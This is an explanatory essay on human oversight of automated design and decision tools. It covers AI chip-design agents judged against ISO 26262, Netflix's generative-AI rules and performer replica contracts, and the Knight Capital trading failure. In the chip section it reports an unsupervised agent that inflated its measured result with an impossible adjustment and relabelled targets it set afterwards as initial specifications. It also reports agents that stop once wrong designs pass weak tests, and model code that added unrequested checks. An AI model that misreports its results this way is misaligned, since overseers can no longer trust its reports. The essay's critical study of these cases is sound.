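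*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) grades uses of AI by combining the harm a wrong output could do with how independently the model acts, from improving an engineer's draft to acting with no oversight. ISO 26262 does not grade autonomy separately. Autonomy affects the grade only through tool error detection (TD), when a person who used to catch errors no longer sees the output.

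Official rules for AI design tools are still being developed. Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, list a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. HORIBA MIRA expects the third edition of ISO 26262 in late 2027 (*Evolution of Functional Safety*, 2025). The existing ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI inside the vehicle. According to the consultancy Model Engineering Solutions, it relies on the ISO 26262 tool clause for the software used to build that AI. In the meantime, another consultancy, LHP, advises companies to determine the TCL for each AI workflow rather than assume TCL1.

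### Correct and still unwise

Under ISO 26262, a sophisticated language model with a good independent check can be TCL1, while a ten-line script with no check is TCL3. This is a strength of the standard because engineers can decide whether a model can do a particular job without first settling how intelligent it is or whether they trust AI in general.

But the method needs a standard of correctness, because TD is about catching *erroneous* output. Layouts A and B from the speed and power example are both correct, so an equivalence checker would pass either one. If the synthesis tool set the trade-off weight itself and picked the layout that suited the product less well, there would be no malfunction to detect, and the tool would still be TCL1.

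The same can happen with safety margins. Suppose the specification allows a braking chip to reach 125°C, and the tool produces a smaller layout that reaches 124°C. The layout meets the specification, but an experienced engineer might want more room for dust, ageing and a hot day in traffic. A tool that minimizes area tends to use up that room.

The specification may have been at fault, as is often the case, and the engineers should have written 110°C. Part 8 has a separate clause on specifying and managing safety requirements, but engineers can write down only the preferences they have thought of. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification of a vehicle's intended behaviour (Simkin, 2021), but it applies to the vehicle and does not grade the tools that design its parts. ISO 26262 also excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, according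 to BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes*, so it does not cover a design that is merely slow or wasteful.

Tan distinguishes a sound checker, which correctly applies the formal specification, from a faithful specification, which captures what people require. Proving that the checker is sound does not establish that the specification is faithful. For some requirements, competent experts may disagree about whether a design meets them.

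In Tan's trial, an AI system wrote a program that generates the shape of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. The program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses were also favourable, but there was not enough evidence that they would hold in a more finely divided simulation. Under Tan's procedure, the stress results therefore did not count as a pass, and the question went to an engineer.

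A worse design choice can score better on a code checker. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, tested a coding assistant with AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. The best model's C code broke 1.22 coding rules per function, compared with 2.45 for code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped. The model's code was not necessarily safer. It tested for invalid data in every function, which improved its score, while the engineers often left out tests that another part of the program had already done. Repeated tests take up memory and complicate the timing of a small embedded computer. The model's code in effect gave up space and speed for local caution, a tradeoff nobody had requested.

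Under DO-330, tool developers who add a requirement that they cannot trace to anything the user asked for must label it a "derived requirement" and evaluate its effects. A chip team could do the same with a design tool's choices, listing each weight or margin that no requirement determined and having an engineer review it before tape-out. The team would have to make this list itself, because the tool confidence level (TCL) doesn't identify those choices.

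## An AI agent designs a processor from 219 words

In December 2025, a chip-design startup called Verkor gave an AI agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a processor and left it to work for 12 hours. The agent produced a finished layout in the file format that companies send to the factory. The paper *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) prints the full description and parts of the agent's working documents, so outsiders can compare the description with what the agent built and look for choices that no requirement determined.

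### The 12-hour run

Verkor wanted a processor core, VerCore, that could run programs written for RISC-V, an openly published set of basic processor instructions. The core had to have a five-stage pipeline, in which the processor fetches one instruction while it decodes the previous one and does the arithmetic for the one before that. Verkor wanted the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard speed test for small processors. It also set a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz and a limit of 1.5 on cycles per instruction (CPI), the average number of clock ticks the processor spends on each instruction.

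Design Conductor is software that steers large language models through a long job, keeps notes for them and connects them to design tools. It first wrote a design proposal describing each pipeline stage. A subagent, a separate session of the same system, then reviewed the plan for the multiplier by tracing seven situations tick by tick. It listed two major concerns and three minor ones, yet its verdict was "approve with minor concerns". This kind of review can catch slips, but it is a weak independent check because the same misreading of the brief could easily appear in both the proposal and the review.

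The agent wrote the circuit in Verilog, a hardware language, and tested each part. It then ran whole programs on the simulated circuit and on Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor, and compared the results. In one test, the circuit wrote a value to register 5 when Spike had written one to register 2. The agent found that the processor had carried out the instruction after a jump, which it had already fetched and should have discarded. The proposal had included the discarding step, so rereading the proposal would not have exposed the fault.

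Once the test results matched Spike's, the agent moved on to timing closure, which means changing a circuit until every signal arrives within its clock cycle. It read the timing reports and rewrote the slow parts. The final layout ran at 1.48 GHz and scored 3261 on CoreMark, a score Krishna and colleagues compare to that of an Intel Celeron from mid-2011.

The agent could have kept going, but Verkor's staff, who were on the loop, stopped it after it had used a certain amount of computation. The clock was still 7.5% short of the target, and "Aim for 1.6 GHz" does not specify how large a shortfall is acceptable.

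### What the brief fixed and what measurement settled

Verkor made most of the architectural decisions itself, and the agent only had to implement them. The brief specified the instruction set, the five stages, the type of storage for the registers, the connections to memory and the points in each tick when signals had to be ready.

The specification left the branch penalty open. A branch is an instruction that may send the program somewhere else, and the processor fetches the instructions after it before it has determined whether the program will jump. If the program jumps, the processor discards those instructions and loses one or more clock ticks. Limiting the loss to one tick requires resolving the branch earlier, which adds comparison logic to the slowest path in the circuit and can force a slower clock.

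The agent took versions with a one-cycle penalty and versions with a two-cycle penalty all the way to a layout, and the one-cycle design came out ahead. As a hypothetical example, if 15% of instructions are branches that jump and the one-cycle version averages 1.20 cycles per instruction, the two-cycle version would average 1.35. It would then need a clock 12.5% faster to match the one-cycle version, or about 1.67 GHz against 1.48. Timing tools can check whether the circuit reaches that speed, so nobody has to weigh one benefit against another.

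The answer still depends on the test. Software with few branches would lose less from the longer penalty and might run better with the faster clock, so Verkor chose between a shorter penalty and a faster clock when it picked CoreMark.

In a more recent project, Architect Labs, another startup, had AI agents design a new type of processor called Frostbite. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose 25 test programs, and the agents could use ten of them to tune the design. In simulation, Frostbite was 6.02 times as efficient as a conventional core on those ten programs and 3.83 times as efficient on the other 15. Both figures are large, but the gap suggests that some of the gain is specific to the ten programs used for tuning.

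### The choices nobody specified

Krishna and colleagues found that one line of the brief, the limit on CPI, made a large difference. Without it, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches and at forwarding (passing a result straight to the next instruction that needs it). When the brief included the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and checked that the design complied.

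This is a little surprising, because the brief also set the goal of the best possible CoreMark score, and a high CPI lowers that score. Instructions per second equal the clock rate divided by the CPI. A processor at 1.6 GHz with a CPI of 2.0 completes 0.80 billion instructions per second, while one at 1.48 GHz with a CPI of 1.5 completes about 0.99 billion. An agent that focuses on reaching 1.6 GHz could therefore end up with the slower processor. The overall goal already covered CPI indirectly, but a separate limit probably gave the agent something definite to measure as it worked. So stating an objective may not be enough if the agent rarely checks its work against it.

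Power is a more serious gap, because the brief sets no limit on power or area and the published results give no power figure. As with layouts A and B, leaving power out sets the trade-off weight w to zero. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but the resulting processor could be wrong for a battery-powered sensor while still matching Spike on every program.

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a later Verkor project in which the brief for an encryption circuit includes the sentence "Power and area do not matter." Both projects gave power and area zero weight, but only the later brief said so. Laufer and colleagues pointed out that readers cannot tell from a finished formula whether an omission was deliberate. A sentence like this one makes that clear and takes a few seconds to write.

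When a specification omits a quantity such as chip area, an agent can use far more of it than the design needs. Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, tested general-purpose coding agents on analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals and are very sensitive to the placement of wires. One agent designed a phase-locked loop, a circuit that generates a steady clock signal. The layout took up 1.50 square millimetres without an area target and 0.279 under a cap of 0.3, and the smaller version still met its specifications. The larger layout would cost more to manufacture.

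A quantity can improve even when the specification leaves it out. In *ChipArc*, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) optimized an encryption circuit with a rule that accepted a change only if it improved a score based on area and estimated running time. The rule did not include energy, but energy per operation still fell by 83% from the naive first version written by a language model, since a smaller circuit that finishes sooner tends to use less. The rule also ignored the timing of the finished layout. The final design had time to spare in each clock tick, which the team could have traded for smaller, lower-power parts.

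According to *What the Architect Owns*, a chapter of an online textbook, the architect's job includes deciding which requirements are fixed and which an automated tool may vary. In the VerCore brief, power was in neither group.

### The checks between a layout and the factory

VerCore never reached its commitment point. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* notes that Verkor had validated it only in simulation, and that the layout uses ASAP7, an academic design kit that models a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. Before a company manufactures a chip, its layout must pass a series of sign-off checks. Under ISO 26262, checks like these could also lower an agent's tool confidence level.

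| Check | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation against a reference | Wrong results in the cases the team runs | Errors in cases nobody runs |
| Formal verification | Violations of a stated property, often within a fixed number of ticks | Violations of a property nobody stated |
| Timing analysis | Signals that arrive too late or too early | Wrong logic, or a clock target that does not suit the product |
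| Design-rule check (DRC) | Shapes the factory cannot make reliably | A circuit that is easy to make but wrong |
| Layout versus schematic (LVS) | Wiring that differs from the intended circuit | Mistakes in the intended circuit |
| Simulation with parasitic extraction | Speed or accuracy lost to stray electrical effects in the wires | Effects missing from the model, such as small differences between matching transistors |
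| Power-grid analysis | Places where the supply voltage drops too far | A chip that uses more power than the product can afford |

An agent can now complete most of this list alone. In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a written specification for a small RISC-V system with memory and connections for other devices. Over 16 sessions, with no human intervention after the start, it resolved 12 recorded problems and produced a layout with no DRC or LVS errors. The layout met its timing target in all nine combinations of operating conditions that the tools analysed. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet.

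Passing the timing check also doesn't show that the speed target was a good choice. At the target of 25 MHz, each clock tick lasts 40 nanoseconds, and the tightest path had 23.92 nanoseconds to spare, which suggests the chip might run at around 60 MHz. Leaving so much room may have been sensible, or it may have wasted more than half the available speed.

ChipOmni also contains an agent that works out the acceptance criteria from the specification. This saves people a lot of effort, but it has the same weakness as the braking example, where a language model wrote both the circuit and its tests.

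Yoshioka had a separate verifier recompute the main results from raw simulation data, and it caught several false passes. In one, an agent reported a signal quality of 66.99 decibels for an analog-to-digital converter that needed at least 60. The extraction tool had treated the stray coupling between wires as if it ran to ground. Correcting this error lowered the figure to 57.67, below the requirement. Every critical failure in the study occurred in a layout that had passed DRC and LVS.

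In another of Yoshioka's runs, an agent worked unsupervised from two short prompts. It set itself a target of 74 decibels, and its layout reached 67.25. It then reported 70.60, after adjusting the data with a calculation that the chip could not perform. It also listed as initial specifications some targets it had written afterwards. An engineer who read only the agent's final report would not have known that the targets had changed.

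Mistakes become much more expensive at tape-out. Optimizing the encryption circuit with ChipArc took 1,492 evaluations and cost $55 in language-model fees, so a bad idea cost a few cents. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for a 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million. So a check that lowers the chance of needing a second set by one percentage point is worth $300,000, before counting the lost months.

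Some chip designs don't require such an expensive commitment. Design Conductor 2.0's largest project, a language-model accelerator called VerTQ, targeted a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its owner can rewire by loading a new file. Until the device is in use, a fault means some debugging and a reload. The same circuit would need a much stricter review if the company later had it made as a custom chip.

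### Wrong designs that pass official tests

The ChipArc team also checked how reliable a passing test is. They examined 448 circuit designs that had passed the official tests of CVDP, a set of chip-design tasks for AI systems, and found that at least 31 were functionally wrong. The real number may well be higher, because they could compare only 216 of the designs with a reference. For the rest, they could only repeat the tests with different random inputs.

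Some of the errors were blatant. One task was to repair a circuit that receives network packets, but the resulting version kept the original fault and still flagged every valid packet as an error. The official procedure tests each design only once, and a stopwatch design passed by chance. It failed in 21 of 40 repeat runs.

The tests were often poor. When Wang and colleagues deliberately put errors into working designs, the official tests caught 74% of the errors that changed the circuit's behaviour. Six of the test programs would pass any design, including one that compared its own model with itself.

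The encryption circuit had a subtler fault. It ignored any start signal that arrived just as it was finishing a job. Simulation had missed this because the tests always left a gap between jobs. A formal check searched every permitted sequence of inputs up to a set length and found a 12-step sequence that triggered the fault, which took eight lines to repair.

These are benchmark exercises, so the 7% error rate does not apply to commercial chips. Krishna and colleagues cite an estimate that verification often takes more than half of a chip project's budget, and no chip company would rely on one run of a short test. But an AI agent that works until its tests pass will stop at the first design that passes, even if it is wrong. The team turned what it found into new tests, which rejected 22 of the 31 wrong designs.

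### Agents that write the specification

The original Design Conductor needed a precise brief. According to Krishna and colleagues, by May 2026 version 2.0 could start from a concept and develop the specification itself. It worked on VerTQ for 80 hours, starting from a page of instructions and a research paper on compressing a language model's working memory.

More of the choices then fall to the agent. In VerTQ, it used 16-bit arithmetic where it could and the more precise 32-bit where it had to, so the results differed slightly from the reference software's. Krishna and colleagues called most of these differences "reasonable accuracy/cost trade-offs". But what counts as reasonable depends on the use, and they intend VerTQ for cars, drones and robots. The largest test covered only 64 tokens (word fragments) of context, because Verkor was short of simulation servers.

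It can also be hard to tell who made a choice. Krishna and colleagues remark that the agent chose very different designs for two versions of the encryption circuit, with a much deeper pipeline in the 7-nanometre version. But they had told it in their brief to pipeline that part deeply. A reader who hadn't seen the brief would credit the agent with a decision that an engineer had made.

Sometimes an agent adds something useful without being asked. Frostbite consists of small processing tiles. Idle tiles take work from busy neighbours, or power down if there is none to take, a feature that TechSpot says nobody requested. The same agents had earlier written a 141-page specification, which the team deleted because many of its numbers proved physically impossible when compared with an actual circuit.

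The large design-software companies are now selling agents too. In July 2026, Siemens announced agents that check their work against its existing simulation and analysis software at every step. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* describes an engineer asking an agent to measure a library of standard circuit parts at every combination of manufacturing quality, voltage and temperature. The engineer's prompt includes "I am going to bed" and an instruction to resolve any problems without help. Siemens says this cuts weeks of work to days.

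This is a good job to hand over because each measurement has a right answer that doesn't depend on the product. It also needs careful checking, since an error in the library will affect every chip that uses it. Siemens' conventional software is independent of the language model, but it still has to be set up correctly, as the false result of 66.99 decibels showed.

Cadence had announced its own agents in June (Evertiq, *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design*, 2026). In October it added Maestro, a family of models that customers can train further on their own designs (Downing, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*, 2026). This training could make the agents better at a company's usual work. It might also teach them the trade-offs in the company's old products, such as a preference for speed over battery life, without anyone explicitly setting those priorities.

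Synopsys followed in September with Autopilot, a set of seven specialized agents. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, reported that Autopilot would be generally available at the end of 2026.

### Engineers in the inner loop

The inner loop of chip design is the cycle of changing a circuit, running the tools and reading the results. There is a strong case for taking people out of it. If an engineer had to approve each of ChipArc's 1,492 evaluations and spent five minutes on each, the approvals would take about three working weeks. The engineer would spend most of that time confirming that a number had gone up or down, and such work encourages automation bias.

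Removing people can also improve the engineering. A human team might estimate the effect of a longer branch penalty because building two versions takes too long, but Design Conductor built both. Yoshioka observed that agents run careful experiments that busy engineers often skip. When one converter lost 8 decibels between the circuit diagram and the layout, the agent removed one type of stray coupling at a time until it found the cause, then rearranged the layout and recovered most of the loss.

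Krishna and colleagues nevertheless argued in March that experienced architects would remain essential. Their agent sometimes treated Verilog, which describes parts that all operate at once, like an ordinary program that runs line by line. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. When a design missed its timing target, it tried a major redesign before looking for simpler explanations. These mistakes wasted computation, but the agent eventually corrected them using the timing reports.

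That part of the case for architects is getting weaker. Two months later, Krishna and colleagues wrote that version 2.0 "effectively solves" the earlier trouble with architectural trade-offs, but they found that it sometimes set overly aggressive goals, such as an unrealistic clock rate. A timing report can show that the circuit cannot reach a clock rate. But if the circuit can reach it and the product would have been better with a slower clock and longer battery life, no tool will report a problem, so someone who knows what the product is for has to catch it.

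With version 2.0, human review became the main bottleneck. The only remedy Krishna and colleagues had found was for designers to think through the limits on power, performance and area before the agent starts. Engineers still have to do the work, but they do it when writing the brief. This would have caught the missing power limit in VerCore.

Tape-out is the other stage where engineers expect to stay involved. Rajendiran (2026) reports in *Agentic AI and the Future of Chip Design* that none of the speakers at a June 2026 industry panel argued that fully autonomous tape-outs were imminent. Most wanted people to keep reviewing and signing off critical decisions, even though several worked for companies that sell AI design tools. *Architectural Claims and Design Loops*, from the same textbook as the chapter on architects, divides the work similarly, with AI systems acting inside the design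 loop while the architect "owns the commitment".

An architect can take responsibility for that commitment only with enough experience to question reports that show no errors. Yoshioka worries that agents are taking over the work that has traditionally given engineers this experience, such as drawing layouts by hand and debugging failed chips. The standard prompts in that study include a request for the agent to list anything that passes DRC and LVS but could still make the chip fail. A good engineer could identify these problems without the agent, and companies will need another way to train such engineers.

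## Netflix's approval rules for computer-generated images

Chip engineers can check a layout against a specification, but most of what matters in a film image can't be checked that way, because there is no correct crowd or skyline. Studios have always had people look at the shots instead. In August 2025, Netflix added written rules on when a production needs approval to use generative AI, meaning software that produces new images, sound or text from a description or an example. Software had determined much of each computer-generated shot long before those rules.

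### How a shot comes together

Suppose a script calls for an office block to collapse in front of a crowd. Artists usually build the shot in six steps. They often overlap or reorder these steps, but a simulated coat, for instance, can't swing until an animator has moved the person wearing it.

| Step | What the artists set | What the software works out |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The building's shape and materials | Small variations, such as thousands of slightly different bricks |
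| Simulation | Gravity, the strength of the concrete and which column fails first | The path of each piece of rubble and the spread of the dust |
| Animation | The main poses and the camera's movement | The positions in between, and how people in a crowd avoid each other |
| Lighting | The place, colour and strength of each light | Lighting levels that match photographs of the real street |
| Rendering | The size of the picture and how much grain is acceptable | The colour of every pixel, and which parts need more computing time |
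| Compositing | Which layers to combine, and the overall look | The outlines of actors filmed separately, and matching colour and grain |

Effects artists rarely aim only for realism. If a simulated tower falls to the right and hides the lead actor, they will weaken a different column and run the simulation again, perhaps twenty times. Although the software determines where thousands of fragments land, a person decides whether the result works for the story.

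### Cleaning up a frame and inventing a face

Rendering offers a clear example of a choice that is only calculation. The software estimates the colour of each pixel by following rays of light along random paths through the scene and averaging the results. Too few rays leave grain in the picture. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of rays, so halving the grain takes four times as many rays.

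If a frame takes one hour to render at 100 rays per pixel, cutting the grain to a quarter needs 1,600 rays per pixel and 16 hours. For a ten-second shot of 240 frames, that adds 3,600 hours of computer time. A denoiser avoids most of that extra time by estimating the clean frame from the grainy one, often with a neural network.

The denoiser can make mistakes, such as removing a distant spark or smoothing away a scar. But the artists have already specified the scene, so they can check the denoiser's output against a correct image by rendering a few frames for the full 16 hours.

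More rendering won't show whether a generated face is the right one. A request for "a frightened crowd in Buenos Aires" doesn't specify how old the people are, what they wear or how frightened they look. Older crowd software also fills in such details, but it uses figures that artists have modelled, in proportions the artists have set. A generative tool takes those proportions largely from its training data unless someone specifies them. A generated street can also determine whether the neighbourhood is rich or poor, and a generated face may resemble a living person whom nobody on the production recognises.

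Netflix's rules cover tools that generate "new and creatively unique media", so they probably don't cover an ordinary denoiser, even one that uses a neural network.

### What Netflix asks of its partners

The rules apply to filmmakers, production companies and the effects firms they hire. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* reproduces much of the text, including five guiding principles:

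- The output does not copy recognisable features of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
- The tool does not store, reuse or train on the production's material.
- Where possible, the tool runs in a secure business environment.
- The generated material is temporary and will not be part of the final deliverables, the files the production hands over to Netflix.
- Nobody uses the tool to replace or create performances, or other work covered by a union, without consent.

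Willison (2025) quoted the same principles from Netflix's page that November.

Partners have to tell their Netflix contact about any intended use. This disclosure may be enough if they can confidently confirm all five principles. Cineuropa lists moodboards, reference images and temporary mock-ups among the uses that need only disclosure. If the answer to any principle is "no" or "unsure", the partner must ask Netflix for guidance before going ahead. Netflix requires written approval if the output includes final deliverables, a performer's likeness, personal data or third-party intellectual property.

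The rules conflict somewhat over small background items. A generated poster on a wall is part of the finished picture, so it fails the fourth principle and appears to need written approval. Yet in its table of example uses, which IP Carrier (2025) reproduces, Netflix tells partners to "use judgment" about signs and posters, because incidental ones may be low risk, and to escalate if the item is relevant to the story. The exception is sensible, but an editor can make a poster relevant months later by holding a shot on it for a few seconds.

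The rules also depend on people reporting what they do, as copyright lawyer Mark Lezama points out in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*. An artist at a subcontractor who extends a wall with a generative button in an ordinary image editor may not think of it as using AI. Netflix applies the same principles to vendors that combine several tools. Each stage has to meet Netflix's standards, according to afaqs!'s *Netflix sets rules for AI in film and series workflows*, so someone still has to know what happened at each one.

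### Who is bound by each choice

Each of the four triggers for written approval marks a point where a choice starts to bind someone other than the tool's user. The triggers have little to do with how advanced the software is.

Final deliverables affect the audience and everyone who has to continue the story. Viewers will treat any image in a released episode as part of the series. Netflix gives the example of using AI to generate a second killer doll for *Squid Game*. If viewers accepted the doll, later writers and designers would have to work around it. Generated footage can also mislead viewers, so Netflix wants partners to avoid a fake news segment in which a real journalist delivers an invented statement, even if it only plays in the background.

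A performer's likeness affects their reputation and future work. Netflix urges caution about altering an actor's lips or face to fit dialogue that was not in the script, because viewers will believe the actor performed it.

The commitment point for a picture is delivery, but personal data needs a check before it is uploaded. An artist who uploads the crew's details to an outside service may be unable to get them back, even if the production discards the picture. Unreleased scripts and footage carry the same risk, and partners may not put them into a tool without explicit approval.

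Using third-party material affects people who may never have heard of the production. Netflix gives the example of training an image model on another artist's past work without clearing the rights. It also warns against prompts that refer to a copyrighted photograph or ask for a character with Meryl Streep's nose. A director can approve the character's look but can't give permission on Streep's behalf.

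A supervisor often couldn't see these problems in the finished shot. A picture made from stolen photographs can look exactly like one made from licensed ones, so Netflix needs to know about the inputs as well as the result.

### The collapsing building in El Eternauta

*El Eternauta* is an Argentine science-fiction series that premiered in April 2025, four months before Netflix published the rules. Its creators worked with a production innovation group at Scanline, Netflix's effects studio, and used AI tools to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. In July, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors the sequence was the first final footage made with generative AI in a Netflix original, as *Netflix's first show with generative AI* reports. The Decoder's *Netflix used generative AI to create a VFX scene* adds that the scene used virtual production tools, which combine live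 filming with computer-generated surroundings.

Sarandos said the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with traditional effects tools, and that the show could not have afforded the traditional version. The speed figure is hard to check because nobody made the sequence the traditional way. It also came from an executive speaking to investors, and it is unclear whether it includes time spent on attempts the team rejected.

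Under the August rules, the sequence's appearance in the finished series would be enough to require written approval. The collapse might also count as a key visual element, which needs approval if it is central to the story.

The other triggers depend on details missing from the public accounts. The third-party rule would apply if the artists had asked for the style of a particular photographer, and the likeness rule would apply if they had put a recognisable actor at a window. There is no obvious reason for the sequence to involve personal data, but the team would also need approval if it fed unreleased footage of the street into a tool.

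Netflix would have been approving the work of its own effects studio. That can still be a useful check if the person who signs off is not responsible for the show's budget, since the main reason to approve the work is to save time and money.

Simone Ferriani, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked in Bayes Business School's *Netflix's AI moment* whether AI was there to empower people or replace them. If Sarandos was right about the budget, no effects team lost this job. A production with a bigger budget could use the same tools on a sequence it would otherwise have paid artists to make. In that case, Netflix's rules would require the partner to consider the effect on union work.

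### What performers have to agree to

In the United States, union contracts with the studios also protect performers. Members of the performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified the current film and television contract on 4 June 2026 with 91.42% in favour, according to the union's *Summer 2026* (2026). It runs until the end of June 2030.

The basic rules on digital replicas, which are digital copies of a performer's voice or likeness, come from the previous contract. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains that a producer who wants to scan a performer must give 48 hours' notice, or ask at the time of hiring if the scan is sooner. Before using the replica, the producer needs the performer's consent to a reasonably specific description of what it will do. A clause in the fine print does not count as consent. The producer needs new consent to use the replica in a different project or in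 a way the performer did not agree to. For example, if an actor agreed only to let a replica fall from a collapsing building, the producer must ask again before having it make a speech.

The 2026 contract closes some gaps in these rules, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Studios can now make a replica from ordinary footage of a performance instead of a scan, and the contract makes clear that such a replica has the same protections.

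It also narrows the rule that lets producers digitally alter a performance without further consent if the result stays within how the work was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Suppose an actor says "I never met her", and a writer later changes the line to "I met her once". Previously, a producer might have argued that the altered version followed the new script. Now "scripted" refers only to a script that the performer received by the last day of filming the scene, so the producer needs the actor's consent for the change.

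Dubbing used to be an exception, so a producer could use a replica without the actor's permission to make them speak another language. For productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027, the producer will need consent.

In 2024, SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer could keep using a replica during a strike if the performer had consented beforehand. The new contract bars this wherever the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. Producers must also have a business reason for requesting a scan, although they don't automatically have to tell the performer what it is.

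The negotiation was harder over "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real performers but don't copy anyone identifiable. No individual can give or refuse consent for them, so the union bargains instead. Producers agreed not to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", and they must show that a replica of a real performer could not do as well. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the two sides did not define "significant additional value". If they can't agree on a case, the union can take it to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expected the process to take about a month, which gives a producer on a tight schedule a reason to hire an actor.

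It is less clear how this applies to a generated crowd of a thousand, where few of the figures have a role in the usual sense.

SAG-AFTRA's separate 2025 contract for commercials also requires 48 hours' notice and written consent for replicas, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025). Outside the United States, performers may have to rely on local unions, local law and Netflix's own rules. Netflix operates in 190 countries, many of which Hollywood's union agreements don't cover, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production*. In Britain, the performers' union Equity negotiated collective AI protections as part of a three-year offer and advised its members to accept it. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) gives 30 November as the end of the members' vote.

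### Small changes that add up

Netflix and the unions mostly sort uses of AI into categories, such as a final image or a performer's voice. A production could follow every rule and still make a film that looks different from what its director planned.

Suppose a tool cleans up each new version of a shot and makes it 2% brighter. A supervisor who compares each version with the one before will see almost no change, but after ten rounds the shot is about 22% brighter. In a horror film, that may do more damage than a generated poster. Or suppose a tool fills in the background figures for a hospital drama and makes nearly every doctor a man. Each shot looks fine and each figure is incidental, so nobody escalates anything, even though no writer asked for the pattern that builds up over the season.

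Directors and effects supervisors already review shots, usually many times, and see them again in the edited film. They would probably notice if a horror scene had lost its shadows. Studios already use these reviews to catch drift in human artists' work. Approving every automatic change would also be as impractical as having an engineer approve each of ChipArc's 1,492 evaluations.

This defence is convincing for anything a director can see in one sitting. It is less convincing for the doctors, because spotting the pattern means comparing shots from different episodes, which may have different directors. A director can also judge only the versions that someone passes on, like the recruiter who sees only 10 of 200 applications.

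Netflix partly recognises the problem in acting, warning that even subtle edits to a performance's emotional tone can have legal or reputational consequences. For lighting and colour, a production could compare every version with a frame the director approved at the start. If the limit were a 5% change in brightness, the tool in the example would exceed it on the third round, and the shot would go back to the supervisor. Changes to the doctors would be harder to catch, because someone would first have to think of counting them.

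## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the rules for automated trading

A trading firm can rarely hold an order for a supervisor to check, as a film studio can with a shot, because its software can send more than a thousand orders a second and each becomes binding when an exchange matches it. On 1 August 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's share markets, reconstructed the morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

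### The old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, filled a customer's order (the parent order) by sending smaller child orders to exchanges. The router had once used a function called Power Peg, with a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

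In 2012 Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

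From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

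Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open, but it was in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because flagged orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

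Knight stopped sending orders after about 45 minutes. By then, it had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks to fill 212 customer orders. It had unintentionally bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of those stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion in the other 74.

### What a person could have approved

Over 45 minutes (2,700 seconds), the router made about 1,480 trades a second, and Knight lost about $170,000 a second. The SEC (2013) press release refers to 4 million orders, while the legal document gives 4 million completed trades. The loss per second is only an average, because the total depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares.

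If approving a trade took five seconds, Knight would have needed about 7,400 people approving trades at the same time. Those people would also have seen little evidence of a problem. The router traded 397 million shares, or roughly 100 per trade, which is an unremarkable size, and nothing in a single child order showed that the customer already had the shares.

The 212 parent orders came in at about one every 13 seconds, so one or two people could have approved them all. Their approval wouldn't have helped, because the customers really had placed those orders.

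The important choices came earlier or concerned the router as a whole. One was how to install the code. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight had also made a small mistake far more dangerous by keeping dead code on live servers and then reusing its flag.

Knight also had to decide what would happen when a position passed its limit. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed it within the first second. Knight's staff were on the loop, but their main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and lagged when trading was heavy. It also did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already.

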